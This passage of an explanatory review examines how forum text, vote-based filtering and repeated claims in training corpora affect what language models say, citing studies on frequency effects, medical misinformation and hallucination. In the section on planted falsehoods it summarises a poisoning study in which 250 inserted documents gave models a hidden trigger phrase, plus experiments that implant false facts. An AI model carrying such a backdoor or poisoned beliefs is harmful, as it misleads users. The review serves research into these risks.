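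Some developers also add forum text as a separate source. Gao, Biderman and colleagues did so in *The Pile* (2020), an early open corpus, as did Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta in *LLaMA* (2023) and Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues in *Dolma* (2024), a predecessor of Dolma 3. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small research models trained on an unusually large amount of Reddit text. Dolma 3 has no separate forum source. It is 76% Common Crawl pages, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code, and its forum text is among the web pages.

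Reddit content reappears later in training, however. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" phase in which the developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text. Questions and answers that a language model had generated from Reddit content made up 5.9% of that text. Such rewriting could correct an error, but it could also remove the signs that a claim was a joke or that other users disputed it.

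| Training text | Forum source listed separately | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Stack Exchange | 5.1% |
| LLaMA | Stack Exchange | 2.0% |
| Dolma | Reddit | just under 3% |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | Reddit | 11.9% |
| *Olmo 3*, midtraining | Questions and answers generated from Reddit | 5.9% |

### Licensed forum data

The largest AI companies can also buy forum text. In February 2024, Reddit agreed to give Google real-time access to its content for $60 million a year, and a few months later it made a similar deal with OpenAI for an estimated $70 million, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Stack Overflow also signed agreements with both companies in 2024.

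Quartz (2026) reported that the Reddit agreements allow both companies to train models on the content. In July 2026, Google's agreement was close to expiring. Google and Reddit were discussing a renewal, but Reddit's managers had also talked about cutting Google off because its AI answers were taking visitors away from Reddit. The revenue category that includes licensing brought Reddit $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of its total revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*.

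Reddit is meanwhile closing the free routes to its data. It plans to shut its public data API, which lets programs download posts, in March 2027 but will keep existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Reuters reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, outlined a plan in late October 2026 to require a login for most content. Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself. A federal court sent the case back to a state court in March 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). If the new barriers work, future open corpora will contain fewer recent Reddit threads than licensed corpora, although older copies will still circulate.

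A licence to train on Reddit doesn't show how much of its text a company uses. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details about how the company built its dataset, and the leading laboratories still publish little about their data. Outsiders don't know what share of the text behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude comes from forums, or whether the developers use votes to select forum text. The open corpora offer the best evidence, but commercial ones may differ considerably.

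### Votes as a filter

OpenAI used Reddit votes to select the training text for GPT-2, one of the first widely known large language models. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues describe collecting web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for points from votes. They took the votes as a sign that people had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting corpus, WebText, had slightly more than 8 million documents. It contained the linked pages rather than the Reddit discussions, so the votes selected text published elsewhere.

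The threshold of 3 points was low. A Reddit post starts with one point, so it needed only two more upvotes than downvotes, and the median post in Glenski and colleagues' experiment ended with a score of 2. A single lucky vote could decide whether a rarely shared page got in. A widely shared page had many chances, because only one of its posts had to reach the threshold. The rule therefore favoured popular pages, but it gave the most popular ones no extra weight, because a page counted once whether its post had 3 points or 5,000.

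Karma had a wider influence on GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues drew 22% of its training text from an enlarged WebText, although WebText made up only about 4% of the tokens they had collected (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They also trained a classifier to select Common Crawl pages that resembled WebText and a few other trusted sources. A page could now be included because it resembled pages Reddit users had upvoted, even if no Reddit user had seen it.

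The LLaMA researchers took the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites and sorted the answers to each question by votes, from the highest score to the lowest. A language model processes text from left to right, so it learned to predict the top answer right after the question, and the other answers after the top one. A base model trained this way will tend to imitate a top answer when given a new question in the same format. Corrections in lower-scored answers stay in the training data, but the model has learned to predict them only later in the text.

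Developers of more recent open corpora still filter some of their data by popularity. In *Dolma*, Soldaini and colleagues dropped Reddit comments with fewer than three votes. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 kept code only from GitHub projects with at least two stars, which users give to projects they like.

Forum votes probably have their widest influence through *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), or DCLM, whose web pages supplied most of OLMo 2's pretraining text. Li and colleagues filtered Common Crawl with a classifier whose examples of good text were conversations for training assistants, mostly written by GPT-4, and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Votes on one forum therefore helped determine which pages were kept from across the web. The classifier uses only words and pairs of neighbouring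 words, which may reveal a clear explanatory style but are weak evidence of whether the explanation is true.

Filters like this also change how much forum text remains. Wettig and colleagues found that the DCLM filter raised the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%, while the FineWeb-Edu filter, which scores pages for educational value, cut that share to 4.4%. Both filters raised the share of question-and-answer forums.

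### Votes as a reward

Votes can also influence post-training. Developers often train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher numbers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If it gives the two answers the numbers r₁ and r₂, it puts the probability that the first is better at

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

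and training raises the probability of the marked answer. Developers often pay people to do the marking, but forum votes are a cheap substitute.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models first on pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on comparisons made by people. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. An insecure answer with 14 votes and a secure one with 5, the averages in Chen and colleagues' Java sample, would score 4 and 3, so the model would be trained to prefer the insecure code. If the asker had accepted only the secure answer, both would score 4.

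The logarithm and the rounding reduce the effect of herding. For an answer with many votes, a 25% increase, like the one the planted upvotes caused on the news site, adds about 0.3 before rounding, so it would change the rounded number only about one time in three.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta dealt with early votes in another way when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which accompanies *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022). It contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and law. To offset the head start of older comments, the researchers used a pair only if the newer comment had the higher score. For example, a comment posted at noon with 60 points counts as better than one posted at nine that morning with 40.

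This removes the simplest advantage of being early, but copying can still affect the scores. Whoever wrote the noon comment may have read the earlier one and repeated its claim in better prose. A lucky first vote can still help a late comment, and the rule doesn't correct for a misconception that most voters share. The dataset's makers warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

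Herding harms a reward model most when it consistently favours the same kind of answer. Suppose people voting independently would put the right answer above a wrong one in 60% of pairs, and luck with early votes reverses the order in a random 20% of pairs. The right answer then wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. The reward model still learns to prefer the right answer, but more weakly. Random reversals can't change which answer it prefers unless they affect more than half the pairs.

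The result is different when wrong answers have a consistent advantage. They might be quicker to write and so collect votes first, or they might offer an easy fix whose danger most voters don't see. If the wrong answer wins 60% of the pairs for such reasons, the reward model learns to prefer it, and post-training then reinforces the error instead of suppressing it. The calculation shows how this could happen, but whether herded votes have done it to any widely used assistant is conjecture.

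Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publicly carried out the whole procedure in 2023 with a model called StackLLaMA. Beeching and colleagues trained a reward model on Stack Exchange votes, using the scoring formula above, and then used it to train a version of LLaMA. The reward model picked the higher-scored answer 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An answer's text therefore partly predicts its votes, but much of what decides them is either outside the text or too subtle for that model to learn.

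### Forum posts found by search

An assistant with web search can repeat a claim that was not in its training data. A search system finds a few pages that match the question, and the model writes its answer from passages on them. Between August 2024 and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews and the search assistant Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site, and ChatGPT cited it second most, according to figures from the analytics company Profound that CJR reported. Reddit's share was still small because citations are spread over many sites. It received 2.2% of the citations in AI Overviews, 6.6% in Perplexity and 1.8% in ChatGPT.

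In May 2024, when people asked Google why cheese was sliding off their pizza, its AI Overviews suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Journalists traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, acknowledged that AI Overviews had used sarcastic forum posts and said Google had limited the use of user-written content in answers where it could mislead.

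The glue recipe is a poor example of forum consensus, because it came from one person's joke. In pretraining, thousands of ordinary pizza recipes would have outnumbered that post, but a search system can give the model a single page with nothing to contradict it. A search can also return five threads that all copy one person's answer, and the assistant can then cite five sources even though they all rely on the same person.

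### Model-written text in the next corpus

People also post chatbot answers on forums, where later crawls can collect them. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a detector over posts from three sites. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it classed as AI-generated rose from 2.1% to 39.0% on Quora and from 1.8% to 37.0% on the blogging site Medium, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. ChatGPT did not exist in January 2022, so many of the earliest detections were probably false alarms, and Reddit's true share in 2024 may have been below 2.5%. CJR reported that by 2025, companies were flooding some Reddit threads with AI-generated posts to make their brands more visible.

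In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to it. Fewer active users may mean fewer people to correct old answers.

Recycled text can strengthen, preserve or weaken a popular falsehood, depending on what the models write. In the imaginary corpus from earlier, 70% of the documents called the Great Wall visible from the Moon, and a model using greedy decoding repeated the claim every time. If its posts made up 39% of the next corpus, as on Quora, and the rest stayed the same, the share making the false claim would rise to 0.61 × 70% + 39% = 82%. At Reddit's 2.5%, it would reach only 71%. A model that drew its answers in proportion to the corpus would leave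 the share at 70%. If post-training had taught the model the right answer, its posts would lower the share, to 43% at Quora's level.

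## Does repetition in the corpus decide what a model says?

The Great Wall calculations assume that a model repeats a claim more often when more documents make it. A model shows a *frequency effect* when its answers depend on how often a claim occurs in its corpus. Researchers look for this effect by counting the documents that make a claim and comparing the counts with the model's answers. They have found strong effects for true claims. There is less evidence on false claims, partly because they are harder to count.

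### How to count a claim

People can word a claim in so many ways that searching for one sentence won't find every version, so most researchers search for a pair of names instead. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence to estimate how many could teach a model that the poet was born there. They read a random sample of 300 documents that their method had picked out for various questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help.

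Such *co-occurrence counts* are even less reliable for false claims. A page that blames vaccines for autism and a page that debunks the idea both contain the words "vaccines" and "autism", so a simple count includes both. It also includes pages that use the two words in unrelated passages.

Someone therefore has to check the claims in each document, and researchers usually leave this to another language model because there are so many documents. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for about 14,000 questions. They retrieved the 100 best-matching documents for each, kept those that contained the answer, and used a language model to judge whether the surrounding text answered the question. For a question about who had won the previous year's NCAA women's basketball title, the answer was South Carolina, but the matching document only described another team's loss to South Carolina.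 The check eliminated about a tenth of the questions that had seemed to have an answer in the corpus.

Correcting corpus counts for irrelevant documents also makes them better predictors of a model's answers. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested models on hospital abbreviations such as "CA", which can mean cancer but means California on most web pages. They measured the rank correlation between accuracy and frequency, which is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.66 with raw counts and from 0.56 to 0.72 with corrected counts.

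### Do models know common facts better?

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions. It correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training corpus, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human answers to a second set of questions, and people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

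Changing the corpus is a better test. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on C4, a cleaned set of Common Crawl pages, and then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the trivia questions. Accuracy fell a lot on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents. It fell little on those that had few, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly either. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and made the second model slightly worse in general, but losing the relevant documents probably explains most of the drop in accuracy. The experiment compares having all the relevant documents with having none, so it doesn't show how much each extra document adds.

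Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested how well OLMo, an open model trained on Dolma, recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages at different points in its training. By the last point they tested, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance that the model recalled it.

That figure describes the overall trend, but counts are much less useful for predicting single facts. The researchers also predicted whether the model would get each fact right by checking whether the fact's count passed a cut-off, which they chose separately for each language to give the best results. The predictions were right for 60% to 84% of facts. In English they were right for 82%, but the model knew about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate.

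Many of the failed predictions in other languages involved facts that the model recalled even though they were rare in that language. Catalan had 384 such cases. The researchers attribute most of these cases across languages to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. They did not test whether falsehoods transfer in the same way, but if they do, an error popular in English could surface in a language where few people have written about it.

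Gu and colleagues used nanochat, a family of small models pretrained only on educational web pages. They had checked which documents answered each question, so they could reliably group the questions by the number of those documents, from "rare" (one to five) to "high" (more than fifty). Accuracy more than doubled from the rare group to the high group, except in the smallest models (561 million parameters), which answered only about 1% of questions correctly however common the answer was. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, frequency mattered less, but the models still did better on answers that were common in the corpus.

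A model's size can partly make up for a fact's rarity. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the accuracy of 16 of the models with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(α log P + β log S + γ))

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. In the Llama family, a model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all four families, a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores.

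A claim that is common in one corpus is usually common in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97. Models from different companies could therefore learn the same popular falsehoods, although these correlations were measured on true facts.

How often a term appears on the web can still differ sharply from how often people use it. The abbreviation AVSS, for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the hospital notes that Jia and colleagues used, but they estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. Every model they tested failed the question about it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training corpus is not public.

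### Twelve disputed medical claims

All of these results concern correct answers. Jia and colleagues also examined false or disputed ones, using 12 medical claims. For each claim, they took up to 100 documents in which the two key terms appeared close together and asked GPT-4o whether each document supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. The *support ratio* is the number of supporting documents as a share of those that took a side. The table gives this ratio for three open corpora, and the estimated total number of supporting documents in Dolma.

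| Claimed link | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama | Supporting documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a diet) and cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% | – | 35% | 27,000 |
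| Masks and oxygenation | 29% | 0% | 33% | 390 |
| Chelation and autism | 23% | 44% | 24% | 990 |
| Chelation and cancer | 20% | 19% | 0% | 780 |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | – | 4% | 7,000 |
| MMS (a bleach) and autism | 6% | 58% | 5% | 120 |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

One claim can have more supporting documents than another but a lower ratio of support to opposition. The claim that vaccines cause autism has by far the most supporting documents in Dolma, but roughly 100,000 others oppose it. Magnet therapy has only 330 supporting documents and even fewer opposing ones. Some opposition is normal even for well-established facts. Of the Dolma documents that took a side on whether the measles vaccine is safe and effective, 17% disputed it.

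Jia and colleagues then asked four general-purpose assistants about each claim in two ways. One was a direct question, such as "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?" The other was a *presuppositional* question, which took the claim for granted, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" The assistants endorsed the claim in 10% of replies to direct questions and 31% of replies to presuppositional ones. They denied it in 85% and 54%, respectively. Models with extra medical training endorsed it in 17% of replies to direct questions and 27% of replies to presuppositional ones.

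The wording of the question therefore mattered a great deal, even though the corpora were the same. One possible reason is that a model responds to how often a claim appears in texts that resemble the question. People who write "how does chelation therapy treat cancer" mostly believe that it does, while scepticism is more common on pages where people ask about evidence. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes the same weakness in another model, Minerva-7B, which corrected falsehoods when asked about them but tended to accept them when a question presupposed them.

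Three of the four assistants had public corpora, so Jia and colleagues could compare their answers with the documents. None of the three denied the claims about magnet therapy or fluoride, which have the highest support ratios in Dolma. Across all the claims, the replies' endorsement scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. The researchers conclude that the ratio is the better predictor.

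The sample is too small to establish this. If two rankings of twelve items were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.28 or stronger, in either direction, more than a third of the time. With four models and twelve claims, each type of question got only 48 replies, so the rise from 10% to 31% is from about 5 replies to 15. The ratios are also rough. Even if all 100 documents on fluoride had taken a side, the margin of error around 61% would be about 10 percentage points.

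A larger sample would still not show why a model denies a falsehood. Famous falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, attract more debunking, which lowers their support ratio, and developers are also more likely to correct them in post-training. Either could explain the denial. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did for true facts.

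The supporting documents, which came mainly from commercial sites, blogs and news, included few pages from research papers, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians.

### What planted falsehoods show

Researchers can control how many false documents a model sees by adding them to the training text themselves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the added documents taught models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. For every model, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

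The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so the model had no other text from which to learn what should follow it. The support ratio of the planted behaviour was in effect 100%. A false claim about vaccines has to compete with thousands of documents on the same subject, so we can't assume that 250 documents would be enough to make a model repeat it.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the training of small open models on competing true and false statements about 52 facts. One false statement was that Marseille is the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. False answers replaced correct ones while the share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so the models did not become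 more hesitant.

This is direct evidence that repetition can make a model produce a falsehood, and that the share of false statements matters. But the setting was artificial, because the models saw only these statements during the extra training. The models had also already learned many of the right answers, which gave surprisingly little protection, since common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. A model trained on both the true and false versions from the start may behave differently, as happened with the mathematical problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026).

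*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested a falsehood that had circulated on Facebook during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons, but had charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained an open model on text that included the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral passages. The model then gave the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers after the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected ones and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. The effect varied between training runs, from 2 answers in 12 to 8 in 12.

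Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 133 or 13. The model had learned the story more firmly than the number, so people who retell a rumour with different details may still reinforce the same error.

A model can also give a false answer when asked directly without relying on it in other tasks. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries' capitals. The models preferred the false capital on 96–100% of direct questions. In a guessing game that depended on the same fact, their answers led to the false capital only 3–21% of the time.

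Jia and colleagues cite a similar test, a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues, who inserted false medical claims into a pretraining corpus and found that even small amounts affected what the models wrote. Clinicians judged how harmful the models' text was without knowing which model had written it.

### Inventing an answer and learning a wrong one

A model can give a false answer because its corpus contained too little about the subject, or because the corpus contained the false answer many times. More text helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

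Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out someone's birthday from other facts. If it hasn't seen the date, it has to guess. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a well-calibrated base model will guess wrong at a predictable rate, even if its corpus contains no errors.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears only once. If you remove a birthday statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus contains nothing about that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. A well-calibrated model gives roughly 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen. It has to make up those dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong.

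Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements about facts seen exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For s = 20%, E = 364 and a billion statements, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each. The model must then be wrong at least 19% of the time, less δ. Post-training can lower the rate by teaching the model to admit ignorance, though Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which give no credit for doing so work against this.

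Invented answers tend to vary. When Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A model that has learned a popular falsehood is more likely to give the same wrong answer each time.

The bound is a minimum, and models also fail on facts they have seen several times. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, since most articles appear in many places. Yet Smith and colleagues found that models do invent them, especially on obscure topics. Limited model capacity is one likely cause, which would fit with larger models doing better.

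The proof assumes an error-free corpus, so it doesn't cover popular falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues treat those separately, as "garbage in, garbage out". They say that a base model may reproduce errors from its training text, and that post-training removes some of the common ones.

More text of the same kind can teach a model particular facts without necessarily reducing its overall rate of invention. If a second and third document mention someone's birthday, the model is more likely to learn it. But new documents also introduce new people, and Kalai and Vempala point out that the share of facts seen only once often stays constant as a corpus grows.

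More text can make a model more likely to repeat a popular falsehood, because a larger sample removes the effect of chance but not an error that most of the sources share. Suppose 61% of the documents that take a side say that fluoride causes cancer, and a model adopts the majority view in its corpus. If the corpus contains a random 11 of these documents, the false claim has a majority 78% of the time. If it contains 1,001, the false claim practically always does.

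The real corpora fit this reasoning. Dolma has about 15 times as many tokens as C4 and an estimated 5,000 documents that link fluoride to cancer, compared with 130 in C4. The support ratio is 75% in C4 and 61% in Dolma. It falls much further for some other claims, but the corpora differ in their sources and filters as well as their size.

Training on text that addresses the error helps. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, then trained one of the models further on text that left out the affected countries. Its false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals suppressed the false answers.

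Longer pretraining does not reliably fix this either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees examples that are obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". It must then judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance did not improve steadily during pretraining, and the model alternated between following what was true and what only sounded true.

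Popular falsehoods may also be harder to correct with a document found by search. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that when a passage in the prompt contradicted a memorised fact, models were more likely to answer from memory if the subject was common in the training data. The effect varied between model families, and the memorised facts in that test were true.

A model may never recall a bad fix that one programmer posts on a forum, but it can learn the fix if others copy it. Chen and colleagues found 32 versions of the code that accepts every security certificate, and a corpus may contain few other documents on a question that narrow. The frequency studies suggest that a model is much more likely to learn an answer that appears that often, but none of them separated copied documents from independent ones.

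## When documents disagree, does a model follow the majority, the truth or the source?

Suppose 100 documents answer the same question, 40 of them correctly. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 40%. Its answer then depends on which wrong answers the other 60 documents give.

If the mistakes in the 60 incorrect documents are unrelated, they might divide evenly among 12 wrong answers, with 5 documents for each. The right answer, which appears in 40 documents, is then eight times as common as any wrong one, so greedy decoding produces it every time. If all 60 documents instead contain the same copied wrong answer, that answer leads by 60 to 40, and greedy decoding produces it every time. Errors that differ from document to document are *scattered errors*. A *coherent error* takes the same form wherever it occurs, or follows one rule.

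A program can also choose a setting between greedy decoding and drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities. This setting, the *temperature*, is a number T. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities as they were, and as T approaches 0 the output approaches greedy decoding. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, which helps whichever answer is already ahead. If each answer is a single token, the leading answer's probability becomes:

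Truth against 12 scattered errors: 0.40² / (0.40² + 12 × 0.05²) = 0.16 / 0.19 = 84%

Copied falsehood against the truth: 0.60² / (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%

| Chance of the right answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 errors scattered over 12 answers | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| 60 copies of one error | 40% | 31% | 0% |

If the wrong documents in a set of 100 are split evenly among 12 errors, the correct answer is the most common one with only 8 documents. If they all repeat the same error, it takes 51. An error can also be the most common answer when only some of the wrong documents repeat it. With 40 correct documents, 41 of the other 60 are enough. So a forum where people copy one another can do more harm than one with just as many independent mistakes, even if all the copies trace back to two or three people's evidence.

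All this assumes that a model only matches frequencies. Experiments can show whether real models do, and whether anything besides the number of documents on each side affects which claim a model repeats.

### Models that outperform their teachers

The first row of the table describes a model that is right more often than the documents it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this can happen. It treats a training corpus as the work of a group of experts, each equally likely to have written any given passage. A model that learns such a corpus perfectly learns the average of the experts' probabilities. If it draws answers in proportion to those probabilities, it can't beat the best expert, because an average is never higher than its highest member. It can beat the best expert at a low temperature, because it then picks the answer with the most support,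 as a vote among the experts would.

They tested this with chess. Their data came from about a billion games on the website Lichess, and each model learned to predict the next move from written lists of moves. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not play better than the players it learned from.

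Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players blunder in different ways, so their errors cancel out, while players rated 1500 share more of their errors. In positions that came up often, the players' moves did vary less as the rating cap rose, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

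Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a similar experiment with facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about it. In one version, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had an independently chosen wrong belief about each of the others, so the experts' false statements rarely agreed with one another. GPT-2, a small language model, trained on paragraphs by 100 such experts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

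Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often make the same errors, and a majority vote then fails. They argue that a model can still be more accurate than its sources if people write mainly about what they know. Suppose 10 specialists know the answer to a question and 90 other people share one misconception about it. If everyone writes one document, 90% of the documents repeat the misconception. If each specialist writes ten and only a third of the others write one each, 100 documents give the right answer and 30 repeat the misconception. In simulations where experts wrote mostly about their own subjects, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

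This second route still depends on a majority, but of documents instead of people. It fails when people with little knowledge write as much as the specialists do. Question sites let anyone answer, and some users post the same code many times, so expertise doesn't reliably determine who writes there. Both sets of experiments used artificial or narrow material, and neither included experts who read each other's work.

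### Contradictory mathematics

Krestnikov asked whether training gives the truth any advantage beyond its frequency. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice with step-by-step working in the same format, once correct and once wrong.

In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x equals 2x + 15, but a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In the other version, every problem of a given type contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, which would give 2x + 5 for the same expression. Unlike the scattered random errors, this false rule is a coherent error that a model can learn and apply to new problems.

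Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased when errors can take several forms. Suppose a model gives 50% to the right answer and spreads the other 50% over 12 wrong ones. The right answer beats any single wrong answer by twelve to one, although the model has only matched the frequencies. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the wrong ones together:

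share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-making program could have produced for that problem, 12 on average. A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, regardless of the number of wrong solutions. The table gives the average share for the right answer.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
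| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The two largest models had a newer design and answered problems that were not in their training text, so their rows are not strictly comparable with the others.

At 86 million parameters, the right answer got 59.0% of the probability when the wrong answers were random errors, nine points more than its frequency explains. On a second corpus, it got 59.4%. The usual comparison with a single wrong answer would have shown 77.6%, which overstates the advantage threefold. When the wrong answers followed a false rule, the right answer had no advantage at any model size. Shares slightly below 50% arose because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov used only solutions of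 equal length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

Small models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in their training text, so the low figures for the smallest models don't show that they favoured random errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the right answer only a 64% share of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the model with 86 million parameters.

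With greedy decoding, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. Part of this gap comes from the effect in the worked example, where random errors spread probability across different wrong answers and leave the right answer the most likely.

### When the false answers are more numerous

Krestnikov also varied how often the false rule appeared. When it appeared in 60% of the solutions, models rated the false answer above the right one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90%. These figures come only from models with 3.5 million parameters. They show how often the models rated the false answer higher, not how much probability they gave it. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would rate the false answer higher in every pair once the false rule appeared in more than half of the solutions,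 so these models followed the majority imperfectly.

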